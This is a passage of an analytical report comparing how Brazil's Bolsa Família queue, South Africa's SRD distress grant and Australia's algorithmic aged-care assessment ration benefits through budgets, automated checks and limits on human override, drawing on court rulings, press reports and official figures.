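In 2019 the programme operated under an earlier law, but its budget limited admissions then too. In May of that year, 264,159 families joined. In June only 2,542 did, and monthly admissions stayed at about that level until at least October. Valfré and Fernandes (2020), reporters at the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*, analysed the government's database and found 1,550,600 families waiting, or about 3.6 million people. At 2,542 admissions a month, admitting them all would have taken some 50 years.

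The ministry's figure, given in reply to a freedom of information request, was 494,000 families. The reporters used a more cautious method, counting only families in extreme poverty whose records were updated in 2019. The ministry acknowledged that it was admitting fewer families and said admissions would return to normal once it had finished planning a reform of the programme. Technical staff suspected that the ministry was saving money for an extra Christmas payment to existing recipients, which President Jair Bolsonaro had promised in his campaign. The reporters did not prove this, but the budget had clearly shrunk, from covering 13.9 million families to covering 13.1 million.

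Seven states in the Northeast, Brazil's poorest region, took the federal government to the Supreme Federal Court in case ACO 3359. They cited official data showing that the Northeast had received 3 percent of new benefits, while the richer South and Southeast had received 75 percent. They later added that the government had removed more than 158,000 families from the program in March 2020, 61 percent of them in the Northeast. The Brazilian Report (2020) pointed out that Bolsonaro was least popular there.

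Justice Marco Aurélio ruled for the states on March 20, 2020, as the pandemic was starting. His order, STF's *Medida Cautelar na Ação Cível Originária 3.359 Distrito Federal* (2020), suspended cuts to the programme while the state of public calamity lasted. It required the government to release money for new families evenly across the states and to produce data justifying the concentration of cuts in the Northeast. The justice wrote of discrimination and retaliation against citizens. He added, in reasoning published by the legal news site ConJur (2023), that one would expect the Northeast to have the most beneficiaries, given its history and present conditions.

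This preliminary ruling relied on the states' figures, some of which are stronger evidence than others. The Northeast already had more recipient families than any other region, so a large share of the removals would fall there in any case. The 3 percent is harder to explain. Ranking municipalities by coverage could produce a low share if those in the Northeast already had high coverage on paper, and the government could have shown this with the data the court had requested. Later in 2020 the states were still asking the court to make the government hand over the data, according to Congresso em Foco. They also wanted the return of R$83.9 million that the government had moved from Bolsa Família to its own publicity. Congresso em Foco's *No STF, União deve se manifestar sobre cortes no Bolsa Família* reports that a conciliation hearing, held after Marco Aurélio had retired, ended with the government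 agreeing to make the states a new proposal.

### The extra money of 2020

A Brazilian president can add money to the budget through a provisional measure, which takes effect before Congress votes on it, but only for urgent and unforeseeable spending. On March 25, 2020, five days after the court's order, Bolsonaro used one to give the ministry R$3.03 billion for strengthening Bolsa Família. By April, the ministry had spent less than 4 percent of that money, according to a paper by Ivan Valente (2020), an opposition deputy.

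It is hard to tell how many families this money took off the queue, because a much larger benefit soon replaced most of the programme's payments. From April, eligible adults could receive emergency aid of R$600 a month, and families on Bolsa Família received it instead whenever it was worth more. The best indication of scale is a World Bank loan of US$1 billion from October 2020, which Jornal do Tocantins reported would help extend Bolsa Família to at least 1.2 million more families. The queue held 1,655,873 families in March, so about 456,000 would still have been waiting if all 1.2 million places had gone to families in it.

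The government increased the budget for emergency aid as more people qualified, whereas Bolsa Família admits only as many families as its budget can cover. The Ministério da Economia's *EM nº 00252/2020 ME* (2020), a memorandum from the economy minister to the president, gives the original estimate for the emergency aid as R$98.2 billion. More people qualified than expected, many of them in no official register, so the government added R$25.7 billion and then R$28.7 billion to pay them. In June the minister proposed issuing government bonds to raise another R$101.6 billion and extend the aid by two months.

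According to the same memorandum, the ministry had identified R$2.38 billion in the Bolsa Família budget that it could cancel and use for emergency aid, but it held back because this might breach the court's order against cuts. The justice's order protected the programme's money but did not require the ministry to use it to admit any particular number of families.

The queue had returned by late 2021, despite any relief in 2020. The National Confederation of Municipalities counted 3.1 million eligible families without the benefit in November 2021 and 2.78 million in April 2022, according to Brasil de Fato. The confederation seems to count more broadly than the ministry, so its figures are a poor basis for judging whether the queue was longer than before.

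### A smaller budget and a new queue in 2025

The queue had almost disappeared by April 2025. Madeiro (2025), in *Bolsa Família Faces Limited Budget, Leaves 750,000 People on Waiting List*, compiled these figures:

| Month | Families waiting |
|---|---|
| May 2015, the longest queue | 1,919,952 |
| March 2020 | 1,655,873 |
| July 2023 | about 966,000 |
| April 2025 | 6 |
| July 2025 | 176,549 |
| August 2025 | 709,135 |
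| September 2025 | 750,451 |

Bolsa Família paid out R$168.3 billion in 2024, according to the ministry's annual report (MDS). For 2025 the government first planned R$166.3 billion for benefits, then agreed with Congress to cut this by R$7.7 billion, mainly to fund cooking-gas vouchers and a grant for school students. The government's leader in Congress, Randolfe Rodrigues, told Jornal Panorama Minas (2025) that the saving came from removing families who did not meet the conditions.

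By August the checks had led the ministry to permanently cancel payments to 576,000 families, mostly because they had not answered a call to correct their records, and to block payments to another 675,000 while it reviewed their records. Some of these families must have had too much income, but others may have qualified and missed a letter. A further 536,000 left in July because they had used up the two years that families could stay on half payments after their income rose.

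New families took many of these places in the first half of the year, so the checks saved less than the government had hoped. Faria found that the ministry then slowed admissions to avoid asking for extra money. In September, 848,000 families had qualified, and the ministry admitted 97,000 of them. In October it admitted 36,000, according to another bulletin, MDS (2025).

Madeiro's figures allow an estimate of the shortfall. The programme had spent R$120 billion by September, and three more months at September's rate of R$12.9 billion would bring the total to R$158.7 billion, just above the budget of R$158.6 billion. September's payments averaged about R$676 per family, so paying all 750,451 waiting families would have cost roughly R$508 million a month, or R$1.5 billion for the rest of the year. The R$7.7 billion that was cut would have covered those payments for 15 months.

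The money went to other programmes for poor households, so the cut was not necessarily a bad decision. But the families who lost out were mostly ones that had not yet received anything. When Madeiro asked whether the ministry would seek a supplementary appropriation, it did not answer.

### An election year

The budget for 2026 was about the same. In May, Paulo Ziulkoski, who leads the municipalities' confederation, told Correio Braziliense (2026) that 3.2 million eligible people were not receiving the benefit "because the government doesn't pay". His figure is for people rather than families, and he represents the town halls that handle the complaints. The ministry did not respond to the newspaper.

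On August 31, the government sent Congress a 2027 budget with R$157.1 billion for the programme and no increase in payments (Máximo's *Bolsa Família não terá reajuste previsto no Orçamento de 2027* (2026)). But less than three weeks later, shortly before the October election, it said that a R$11.5 billion reduction in pension spending had made room for an increase (Jornal de Brasília's *Redução de R$ 11,5 bi em gasto com Previdência abriu caminho* (2026)). Money spent on an increase cannot be used to admit families from the queue. Giving 18.7 million families R$10 more a month would cost R$187 million a month, enough to admit about 276,000 new families at the average payment of September 2025.

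In November, Congress approved R$149.4 billion for social benefits, with 402 deputies and 55 senators in favour, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Congresso libera R$ 149,4 bilhões para governo pagar benefícios sociais* (2026). Such a vote alone does not shorten the Bolsa Família queue, because Senarc must also decide to open more places.

### Does automatic selection keep politics out?

In its reply to Madeiro, the ministry described the monthly assessment of families as "automated and impartial". There is a good case for this approach, because a mayor who could hand out places could also reward supporters and punish opponents. Under the present rules, the municipality registers families but cannot move anyone up the list. The criteria are public and apply nationwide.

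However, people still set the budget and the monthly number of places, which most affect the length of the queue. Senarc may also add other priorities to the ranking, and it chooses the method for estimating municipal poverty. Even if the software applies all these choices impartially, the result can still favour one region or suit the electoral calendar.

Automatic selection did not stop the government from delaying some checks until after the 2026 election. *Pente-fino de Bolsa Família e BPC fica para depois das eleições* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported in August that the government had put off parts of a review covering 3.3 million records. It could not remove families for lacking a home visit until July 2027. *Beneficiários unipessoais voltam a crescer no Bolsa Família perto da eleição* (Tomazelli, 2026) reported the same month that the number of single-person families was rising again.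 The government had an electoral motive for the delay, but this does not prove that it was seeking votes, because municipalities may have needed more time for the visits. Bolsonaro's government had a similar motive in 2022, when the minimum payment rose to R$600 less than three months before an election and the programme received about R$26 billion in extra credits.

Critics can also object that the queue makes a budget decision look like an administrative delay. The ministry acknowledged to Madeiro that admission had no fixed deadline and depended partly on the budget. But it also stressed eligibility and accurate records, and the 750,451 families in the September queue had already met those requirements. Many of them would naturally blame the town hall where they had registered, as Ziulkoski said people were doing in 2026, although the town hall could not admit them.

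Outsiders can check how long the queue is. Valfré and Fernandes could challenge the ministry's figure of 494,000 only because the waiting families were still in the database. The queue was nearly empty in April 2025, so it is hard to argue that long waits are unavoidable.

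## South Africa's distress grant: automated checks and a cap on payment

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, and has kept extending it. About eight million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An agency approves or refuses each person every month, rather than placing them in a queue as Brazil does. People it refuses by mistake look the same in its records as those who never qualified.

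The payment is less than half of the official food poverty line of R855 a month (Institute for Economic Justice, *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August*, 2026). The institute, which is a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued the government over the grant in 2023. They won in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) found that the government had used automated checks to keep down the number of recipients, and that it could not make payment depend on money remaining in the year's budget. The government appealed, and the appeal court had not ruled by November 25, 2026.

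### The application and the checks

The Department of Social Development's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022* (2022) set the rules, and the minister amends them every year to extend the grant. A person must apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant, must then establish that the applicant has no more than R624 a month to live on. Applicants declare their own means, and SASSA tests the declaration with two automated checks.

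The database check looks for the applicant in official records that may indicate an income, such as those of the tax authority, the Unemployment Insurance Fund and the national student aid scheme. The bank check compares the money paid into the applicant's account during the month with the R624 limit. If the results differ, the bank check takes precedence. Both are simple rules, but they depend on data that may be out of date or incomplete. For instance, a former student can fail the database check because the student aid scheme has not removed their name.

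The regulations also apply the bank check to each account separately, so a person who receives R600 in each of two accounts passes, while a person who receives R650 in one account fails.

Anyone SASSA refuses has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal, which then has 90 days to decide. Applicants cannot submit new evidence, so the tribunal may have nothing to consider except the record that caused the refusal. The government conceded at the hearing in October 2024 that this made the appeal too narrow, but the regulations for 2025–26 still contained the ban.

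### How a gift can cost a month's grant

Suppose a woman earns R200 a month from selling vegetables and puts it in the bank. In June, her brother sends her R500.

| Month | Earnings | Gift | Total in the bank check | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | R200 | 0 | R200 | R370 |
| June | R200 | R500 | R700 | 0 |
| July | R200 | 0 | R200 | R370 |

The gift takes her R76 over the limit and costs her R370, so she is only R130 better off. If her brother had sent the money for her to pass on to their mother, she would have been R370 worse off.

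GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* reports that the government defends this result by arguing that any money a person could live on that month should count, including loans and one-off help. A person who receives a gift of R1,000 would not qualify that month but would qualify the next. This rule is reasonable for short-term relief, and R1,000 is more than the food poverty line. It works less well for small gifts. The bank check also misapplies the rule by counting money that a person is holding for somebody else and cannot live on. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley makes the same point about temporary loans.

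Twala instead held that income is money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and that financial support is other regular money the person has a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, the woman in the example would have received her grant in June.

### The payment cap

Regulation 5(3)(a) restricted payments to "the amount appropriated for the 2024/2025 financial year" for the grant. Under regulation 2(11), SASSA "may limit disbursements when funds are depleted". These provisions are an incomplete exhaustion rule because they do not specify whether everyone would get less or some people would get nothing, or in what order. They also make the grant a cash-limited benefit, although the Social Assistance Act describes eligible people as "entitled" to assistance.

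The National Treasury told the High Court that the grant had never exceeded its budget and that nobody had gone unpaid because the money had run out. But the margin may now be thin. Nuusflits' *SRD grant extended to March 2027* puts the allocation for 2026–27 at R36.4 billion. At the appeal hearing, the court heard that the grant had about 8.5 million recipients. Paying that many people costs R3.145 billion a month:

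8.5 million × R370 = R3.145 billion

At that rate, the money would run out in March 2027, the last month of the financial year, and about 3.6 million people would miss a payment. If there are only eight million recipients, the money will last the year, with about R900 million left over.

### Why the money had never run out

The government's own estimate, which Twala adopted, is that more than 18.3 million people have little enough income to qualify. Paying all of them in 2024–25 would have cost:

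18.3 million × R370 × 12 months = R81.3 billion

The budget was R33.6 billion, so the shortfall was R47.7 billion. If SASSA had paid everyone eligible from April, the money would have run out in August.

Twala contrasted the 18.3 million with a budget for 10.5 million. The table shows how many people each budget could have paid for a full year, ignoring administrative costs.

| Budget | Billion rand | Monthly grant | People it could pay |
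|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2023–24 reduction | 44.0 | R350 | 10.5 million |
| 2023–24 | 36.0 | R350 | 8.6 million |
| 2024–25 | 33.6 | R370 | 7.6 million |
| 2026–27 | 36.4 | R370 | 8.2 million |

His figure matches the oldest of these budgets, so the gap was probably even larger by the time he ruled.

The budget shrank partly because SASSA was approving fewer people. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million. Twala said the budget fell from R44 billion to R36 billion because approvals had fallen, and Treasury confirmed that it takes the previous year's spending into account. Wrongful refusals can therefore lead to underspending one year and a smaller budget the next. Somebody who looked only at the grant's accounts would conclude that it had more money than it needed, whereas in Brazil reporters could count the families who had qualified and were waiting.

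Applications and approvals fell most sharply in April 2022, when new regulations made applications online-only. In a month, applications dropped from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes the decline to the digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to automation. The limit rose to R624 that August, after the civil society group Black Sash sued and the government settled. This was in line with the food poverty line at the time, and the limit has not changed since.

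### What the High Court found

Section 27 of the South African Constitution gives everyone a right of access to social security, including social assistance if they cannot support themselves and their dependants. The state must take reasonable measures "within its available resources" to realise this right progressively, by improving access over time. The section does not entitle anyone to a particular sum, but a court can ask whether the state's measures are reasonable, and the state has to explain them.

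Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and Twala thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to correct the government's records. He concluded that the government meant to exclude eligible people, because it knew the data were wrong and used them anyway.

Twala reached a similar conclusion about the bank check. SASSA had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports. The check counted money as income when it was not, and some applicants had no account or shared one with relatives. Twala agreed that such a large grant needs protection against fraud and waste, but held that the state may not save money by designing that protection to keep out people who qualify.

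Twala's finding about motive is less certain than his finding that the checks exclude eligible people, because an agency might keep using a poor check if it has nothing better. The applicants argued that the department had openly admitted designing the barriers to stay within budget, but Twala did not quote such an admission. He relied partly on the government's warning that a narrower definition of income would cost up to R60 billion a year. The warning shows that officials knew how much the broad definition saved, but they may also have believed it was the right definition. The ban on new evidence makes this innocent explanation harder to accept, because a government that only wanted accurate results would have let people correct its mistakes.

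The government argued that the danger posed by the cap was speculative. If the money did run out, eligible people would go unpaid because of a lack of funds, which would not be irrational. Twala replied that the money had lasted only because of the barriers. He said the threat to people's rights was real even if SASSA had never carried it out, and nobody had explained why the distress grant should have such a limit when other social grants did not. He declared regulation 5(3)(a) invalid. His order did not mention regulation 2(11), although it struck down the power to withhold payment that regulation 2(11) describes.

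He then turned to *Blue Moonlight*, a 2011 Constitutional Court case about Johannesburg's duty to house people facing eviction. The city argued that it had no budget for the housing. The court held that this answer was "not good enough" if the city should have planned and budgeted for it to meet its obligations. Otherwise, a government could escape a duty by failing to fund it. Twala applied the same reasoning to the grant, calling it "unconscionable" to budget for only 10.5 million people when the government knew that more than 18.3 million qualified.

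*Blue Moonlight* helps the applicants only if the government already has a duty to pay all 18.3 million, and section 27 makes that duty depend on available resources. The evidence also differs, because Johannesburg gave the court figures for its housing budget but not for its finances as a whole, while Treasury described the country's finances. Twala set out Treasury's figures without analysing them in much detail.

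### What the court left to the executive

Twala declared both the R370 payment and the R624 limit unconstitutional because inflation had eroded them, but he did not set new amounts, which he said was not a court's role. The social development minister had four months to produce a plan, in consultation with the finance minister, for raising both over time; the government had asked for about two years. The plan had to consider inflation, the food poverty line and the need to include everyone living in poverty.

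He also gave SASSA four months to plan how it would pay people it had already approved. The parties agreed that between 10 and 15 percent of them went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed early technical problems and people who had not supplied correct bank details or phone numbers. It said the number of unpaid people had fallen from more than a million to hundreds of thousands.

Without the cap, Parliament could no longer limit spending just by voting a fixed sum. The government could still control the cost through the size of the payment, the income limit and the other conditions, but Twala's judgment required the first two to rise, so ministers would mainly be choosing how fast to raise them.

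They would still need Parliament to approve the money. Under the Social Assistance Act, the social development minister provides grants with the finance minister's agreement and from money that Parliament has voted. Treasury argued that this gave it a veto over the regulations. Twala held that the finance minister has a say over the budget but may not dictate rules designed to reduce the number of recipients. He criticised the department and SASSA for leaving Treasury to answer most of the case.

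### The Treasury's case

Treasury argues that somebody has to pay for any increase in the grant, though it does not deny that people are poor or that the grant has lost value. In 2024–25 the government spent R321.6 billion more than its revenue and needed to borrow R559.6 billion. Interest and other debt costs were rising towards R425 billion a year, compared with R250 billion for all social grants. Treasury was already planning to cut spending by R200 billion by 2026–27. It described borrowing as deferred taxation, and said that higher taxes would fall on a relatively small number of taxpayers and damage the economy. In its view, growth and jobs would help poor people more in the long run.

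Raising taxes can hurt poor people too. In 2025 the government tried to increase value-added tax, which the Institute for Economic Justice opposed. The institute cites a press report that quotes the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, as saying he would not raise anything if he could cut the distress grant instead. The institute considers this proof that Treasury uses the grant as a bargaining chip. His remark could also be a blunt description of the choice he faced.

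Treasury gave the appeal court several estimates of the annual cost, which GroundUp reported:

| Scenario | Billion rand a year |
|---|---|
| The grant as it stood in March 2025 | 35.2 |
| 16.8 million recipients at the existing amount | 70.6 |
| 18 million recipients and an increase for inflation | 93.5 |
| The largest increases in the amount and the income limit | 139.0 |

The second estimate appears to use the old payment of R350, since paying 16.8 million people R370 a month would cost R74.6 billion a year. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, describes R93 billion as additional spending, but the figures seem to be totals. If the R93 billion includes the current R35.2 billion, the extra cost is about R58 billion, which is still almost a quarter of what the country spends on social grants.

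The R60 billion estimate for a narrower definition of income is also ambiguous. Twala described it in one place as an increase of up to R60 billion and in another as an increase to R60 billion. Business Day's *Treasury’s austerity resolve put to test after SRD court ruling* (2025) says the change would nearly double spending, which fits the second version and implies an extra R26 billion or so. Twala was right to call the estimates speculative, but he supported this by quoting *Khosa*, a 2004 case about extending grants to permanent residents. The highest estimate in that case was under 3 percent of spending on grants, while even R26 billion would be about 10 percent.

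Treasury also makes a strong practical point about fraud, warning that the bank and database checks would end if the order took effect. The department deleted the screening questionnaire from the regulations in 2025, so SASSA would have little left to rely on besides the applicant's own declaration. The applicants in the case had suggested a more cautious remedy for the bank check, that SASSA ignore its results until it had fixed the faults, but Twala struck down the provision that authorised the check.

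Finally, Treasury argued that elected politicians should decide how to divide public money. A judge hears from people who need the distress grant, but not from everyone who would lose if the money came from schools, hospitals or child grants. Twala acknowledged that courts are not experts in budgeting. The remaining disagreement is whether a judge can require the government to plan for 18.3 million people without in effect writing part of the budget.

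### Error rates and rejected appeals

Twala found that the checks wrongly exclude eligible people, but he did not determine how many. The applicants cited a 2021 report by a University of Cape Town research unit and a Treasury team, which estimated that old unemployment data could lead to the false rejection of 35 percent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million, under an earlier version of the grant. At the appeal, the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said that some sources put the figure as high as 33 percent. There is firmer evidence that such errors affected individual people. The Institute for Economic Justice submitted affidavits from 79 grant applicants, and Twala noted that the government had not contradicted their accounts of the database checks.

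Brickhill also told the appeal court that there are a million appeals a month and that the tribunal rejects 99 percent of them. He called this "a massive red flag". The rejection rate could be high because most of the original refusals were correct, or because the tribunal checks the same wrong data again. The rate therefore does not show how many people SASSA refused by mistake. A better test would be to visit a random sample of refused applicants and find out what they live on.

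### The appeal of August 2026

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the judges pressed the government hardest on the online-only system. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA offices could not help people too poor to buy a phone. Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Brickhill replied that SASSA had only tested the kiosks at some offices.

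Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, said that the system handled about 15 million people and that replacing it with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". This is a good argument against having officials review every case each month. It is weaker against the court's order on applications, which keeps the online system and lets people apply at an office as well. Nor does it show that officials could not examine the smaller number of cases in which an applicant disputes a particular deposit or record.

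The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court, argued that a bare online rejection is not enough when someone's survival depends on the money. It said people should get reasons that are specific to their case and that they can understand, Roberts reported. The regulations already require SASSA to give reasons, so the dispute is over how detailed those reasons must be. In Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026), the organisation's lawyers warned that automation without such safeguards can deepen inequality.

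Brickhill accepted that the government may control the number of recipients, but said it should do so openly, by changing the eligibility criteria. He also said Treasury had exaggerated the cost by presenting the most expensive options. The R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1 percent of spending on social grants, and the applicants wanted further increases of roughly that size. By their figures, the grant would now be over R470 if it had kept up with inflation. Raising it to R470 for 8.5 million people would cost another R10.2 billion a year. That figure excludes the cost of paying people who would newly qualify under Twala's definition of income, which makes up much of Treasury's estimate.

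If the government loses, it wants at least 12 months before any regulation becomes invalid. It has kept the cap in the meantime, and the *Social Assistance Act, 2004 (Act No. 13 of 2004)* on acts.co.za shows that regulation 5(3)(a) now limits payments to the amount Parliament voted for 2026–27. The institute also alleges that Treasury has used funding conditions to make SASSA extend similar checks to grants for children, older people and disabled people.

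The delay has held up a possible replacement for the grant. The department has finished its work on a policy for permanent basic income support, but its deputy minister told Parliament in November that Treasury had insisted on waiting for the judgment, Damons reported. The government has extended the distress grant until March 2028, but Parliament still funds it one year at a time. The new policy would need permanent funding, which Treasury doubts the country can afford.

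## Australia's home care for older people: an algorithm that assessors could not overrule

In Australia, a trained assessor already interviews each older person who applies for regular help at home, whereas the South African government argued that human decisions on 15 million people would paralyse its system. Since November 1, 2025, however, Australian assessors have not been allowed to change the funding level that a computer calculates from the interview.

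Support at Home is a national programme that pays for services such as nursing, personal care and cleaning for older people. Software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) works out how much funding each person should get and how urgent their case is. The government separately decides how many funded places there are. Most of the public dispute has been about the software, but even people given the right funding level may wait months for a place or receive only part of the money.

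### From interview to funding level

Two sources explain most of the process. One is The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, which covers a Senate hearing held in the first half of 2026. The other is a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The steps are:

1. An assessor interviews the person, which can take up to three hours if their needs are complex. About 24 percent of assessments take place over the phone.
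2. The assessor enters coded answers and, where relevant, the results of up to 11 standard clinical tests. These cover matters such as memory, depression, incontinence and mobility.
3. The assessor runs the software. One algorithm puts the person at one of eight funding levels, and another assigns a priority category.
4. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve funding, checks that the answers describe the person accurately and issues the decision.
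5. The assessor writes a support plan, and the person waits for a place.

The algorithm that sets the funding level consists of fixed rules, according to the national audit office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. As in Missouri, the same answers always lead to the same result.

Assessors can also type notes, but these do not enter the calculation. Suppose a woman can no longer get out of bed alone, and the assessor notes that the neighbour who lifts her every morning is about to move away. Unless one of the coded questions captures this, her funding level will be the same as if the neighbour were staying. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the hearing that including the notes in the algorithm was "not practical" but said they helped assessors write the support plan. Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they did not affect a person's level of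 care or priority.

Each of the 11 tests that the tool combines has its own error rate, and Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that these errors compound. They might, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. To find out, researchers would have to compare the algorithm's levels with the services people turn out to need, and according to Open Forum there are no such studies.

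### Places, waiting times and part payment

Support at Home is a cash-limited benefit with a set number of places. The QLDR's *Report calls for an end to rationing of home care spots* explains that people wait until somebody dies or moves to a higher level of care. Places also open up when the government releases more. Before the 2025 election, the government promised 83,000 new ones. In a September 2025 vote, the opposition, the Greens and some independents forced it to release the first 20,000 early, which got people care sooner but did not add to the promised total. The government planned to release another 20,000 in November and December and 43,000 in the first half of 2026.

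More than 200,000 people were waiting for a place or an assessment, according to the Australian Senate committee's 2025 report *Aged care service delivery*. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Subtracting those people from the total leaves at least 87,000 who had been assessed but had no place.

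On these figures, the second wait would be roughly 11 months. The 63,000 places planned for November to June come to about 7,900 a month, which would clear a queue of 87,000 in that time. Vacated places would shorten the wait, and newly assessed people with a higher priority would lengthen it for everyone else.

The committee asked the government to release all 83,000 places by June 30, 2026, to urgently provide more, and to work towards ending the rationing. It accepted that the pace would depend on how much care the sector could deliver. Extra money does not immediately produce more nurses and care workers, so a larger budget might take time to shorten the queue.

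Some people receive part of their funding while they wait. HelloCare (2026), a news site for the aged care sector, reported in February that interim places paying 60 percent of the assessed amount had become almost standard, and that people often stayed on them for weeks or months. The money for 60 full places can support 100 people at this rate, so more people get some help, but none of them gets all the help their assessment found they needed.

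The television programme Four Corners found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already approved, according to the online petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. Many of them may have been close to death anyway, so the wait did not necessarily cause their deaths. The figure covers the year before Support at Home began, when assessors still had discretion over funding levels, so the shortage of places predates the rule against overriding the algorithm.

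### How assessors lost the override

The department began building prototypes of the tool in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people, and The Medical Republic reports that the assessors could override the tool's result. A national trial began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments of real people in three months.

The department then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data from the national trial. Taylor Fry's report is among the papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The consultancy mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. The review's scope did not include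 whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

The trial collected little data on some conditions. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, or fewer than 660 people, took each of the tests for incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for taking them. Few people took the memory and cognition tests during the first half of the trial, and the department had to remind assessors how important they were. The Senate later complained that the tool underestimates the needs of people with mental health conditions and cognitive problems. The gaps in the trial data make that complaint more plausible but do not prove it.

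Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told the Senate hearing that the choice to use an algorithm had gone through the normal budget process. The hearing also heard that the override was removed in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. When senators asked Pugh who had decided to remove it, he said only that the decision was "made by government".

Assessors heard about the change much later. The department updated the assessors' manual on October 31, 2025, the day before Support at Home began. Assessors could still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as care at the end of life. But the department told them not to use the override function to change an ongoing home care level, such as from 3 to 4. The department described this as a clarification in its talking points for calls to the assessment organisations.

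But Lynda Henderson, a consultant who had been in the tool's design group, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended (HelloCare, 2026).

### Why the department wanted uniform results

In defence, Pugh said that assessors had been inconsistent. The previous programme, Home Care Packages, had four funding levels, and people with similar needs could receive very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 percent of packages were at level four, the highest, but the share was as high as 60 percent in some jurisdictions. He also said that some people had been given more than they needed, and that 4 billion Australian dollars had accumulated unspent in the old programme.

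Older or sicker populations in some areas could explain part of the large difference between 25 and 60 percent, but probably not all of it. When the number of care places is fixed, inconsistent assessments also hurt people who are waiting, because an overgenerous assessment in one town uses money that could have paid for somebody's care elsewhere. The unspent billions are weaker evidence, since people may also leave money unspent because they cannot find a care worker.

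But these figures do not show that a complete ban was necessary. The department could have allowed assessors to depart from the algorithm's result if they gave written reasons, then checked whether some regions or assessors did so unusually often. Some of the old inconsistency would have remained, but the department could have seen and corrected it.

Officials argued that people still had an important role. Atkinson described the delegate as a check and balance, who decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person. This can catch a wrong answer, but it does not help when every answer is right and the funding level still makes no sense to the professional who did the interview. The department could not tell the hearing how often delegates had challenged a result.

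### Requests for review

Anyone who thinks their funding level is wrong can ask the department for an internal review. The Medical Republic gives the figures officials presented at the hearing, and Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives those for early June 2026.

| Since November 1, 2025 | At the Senate hearing | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for review | about 800 | 989 |
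| Finished | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision confirmed | not given | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | not given | 102 |

About 22 percent of all finished requests for review had led to a change by June, but most of the others ended because the person withdrew or had no right to a review. Of the 224 cases in which the department either confirmed or changed the decision, it changed 59 percent.

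People had made only 170 requests in all of 2024–25, so the number rose almost sixfold in about seven months. This is good evidence that more people were unhappy with their results. It does not measure how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a case, and many frail people with a poor result will never ask. A decision can also be changed because the assessor entered a wrong answer, rather than because of an error in the algorithm.

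The providers' association, Ageing Australia, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members see many clients and notice when a result looks odd, but they also earn more when clients have higher funding levels.

People with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to move, speak and swallow within a few years, provided the clearest examples. Scarr's *Senate Speech* described a person with the disease who had sought more support and been assessed with the tool. On June 3, 2026, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of such cases, the government announced a priority pathway for people with this diagnosis. People with other conditions that worsen quickly still depend on the algorithm.

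### The Ombudsman and the Senate committee

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report, released on October 26, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

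The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. The recommendations called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and a body to audit them. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on October 6. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

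Critics have often compared the tool with Robodebt. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* calls this a poor comparison, because Robodebt sent out debt notices without human involvement in individual cases, whereas an assessor still interviews the older person. But the interview is a safeguard only if what the assessor learns can affect the result, and nothing that the coded answers leave out can do so.

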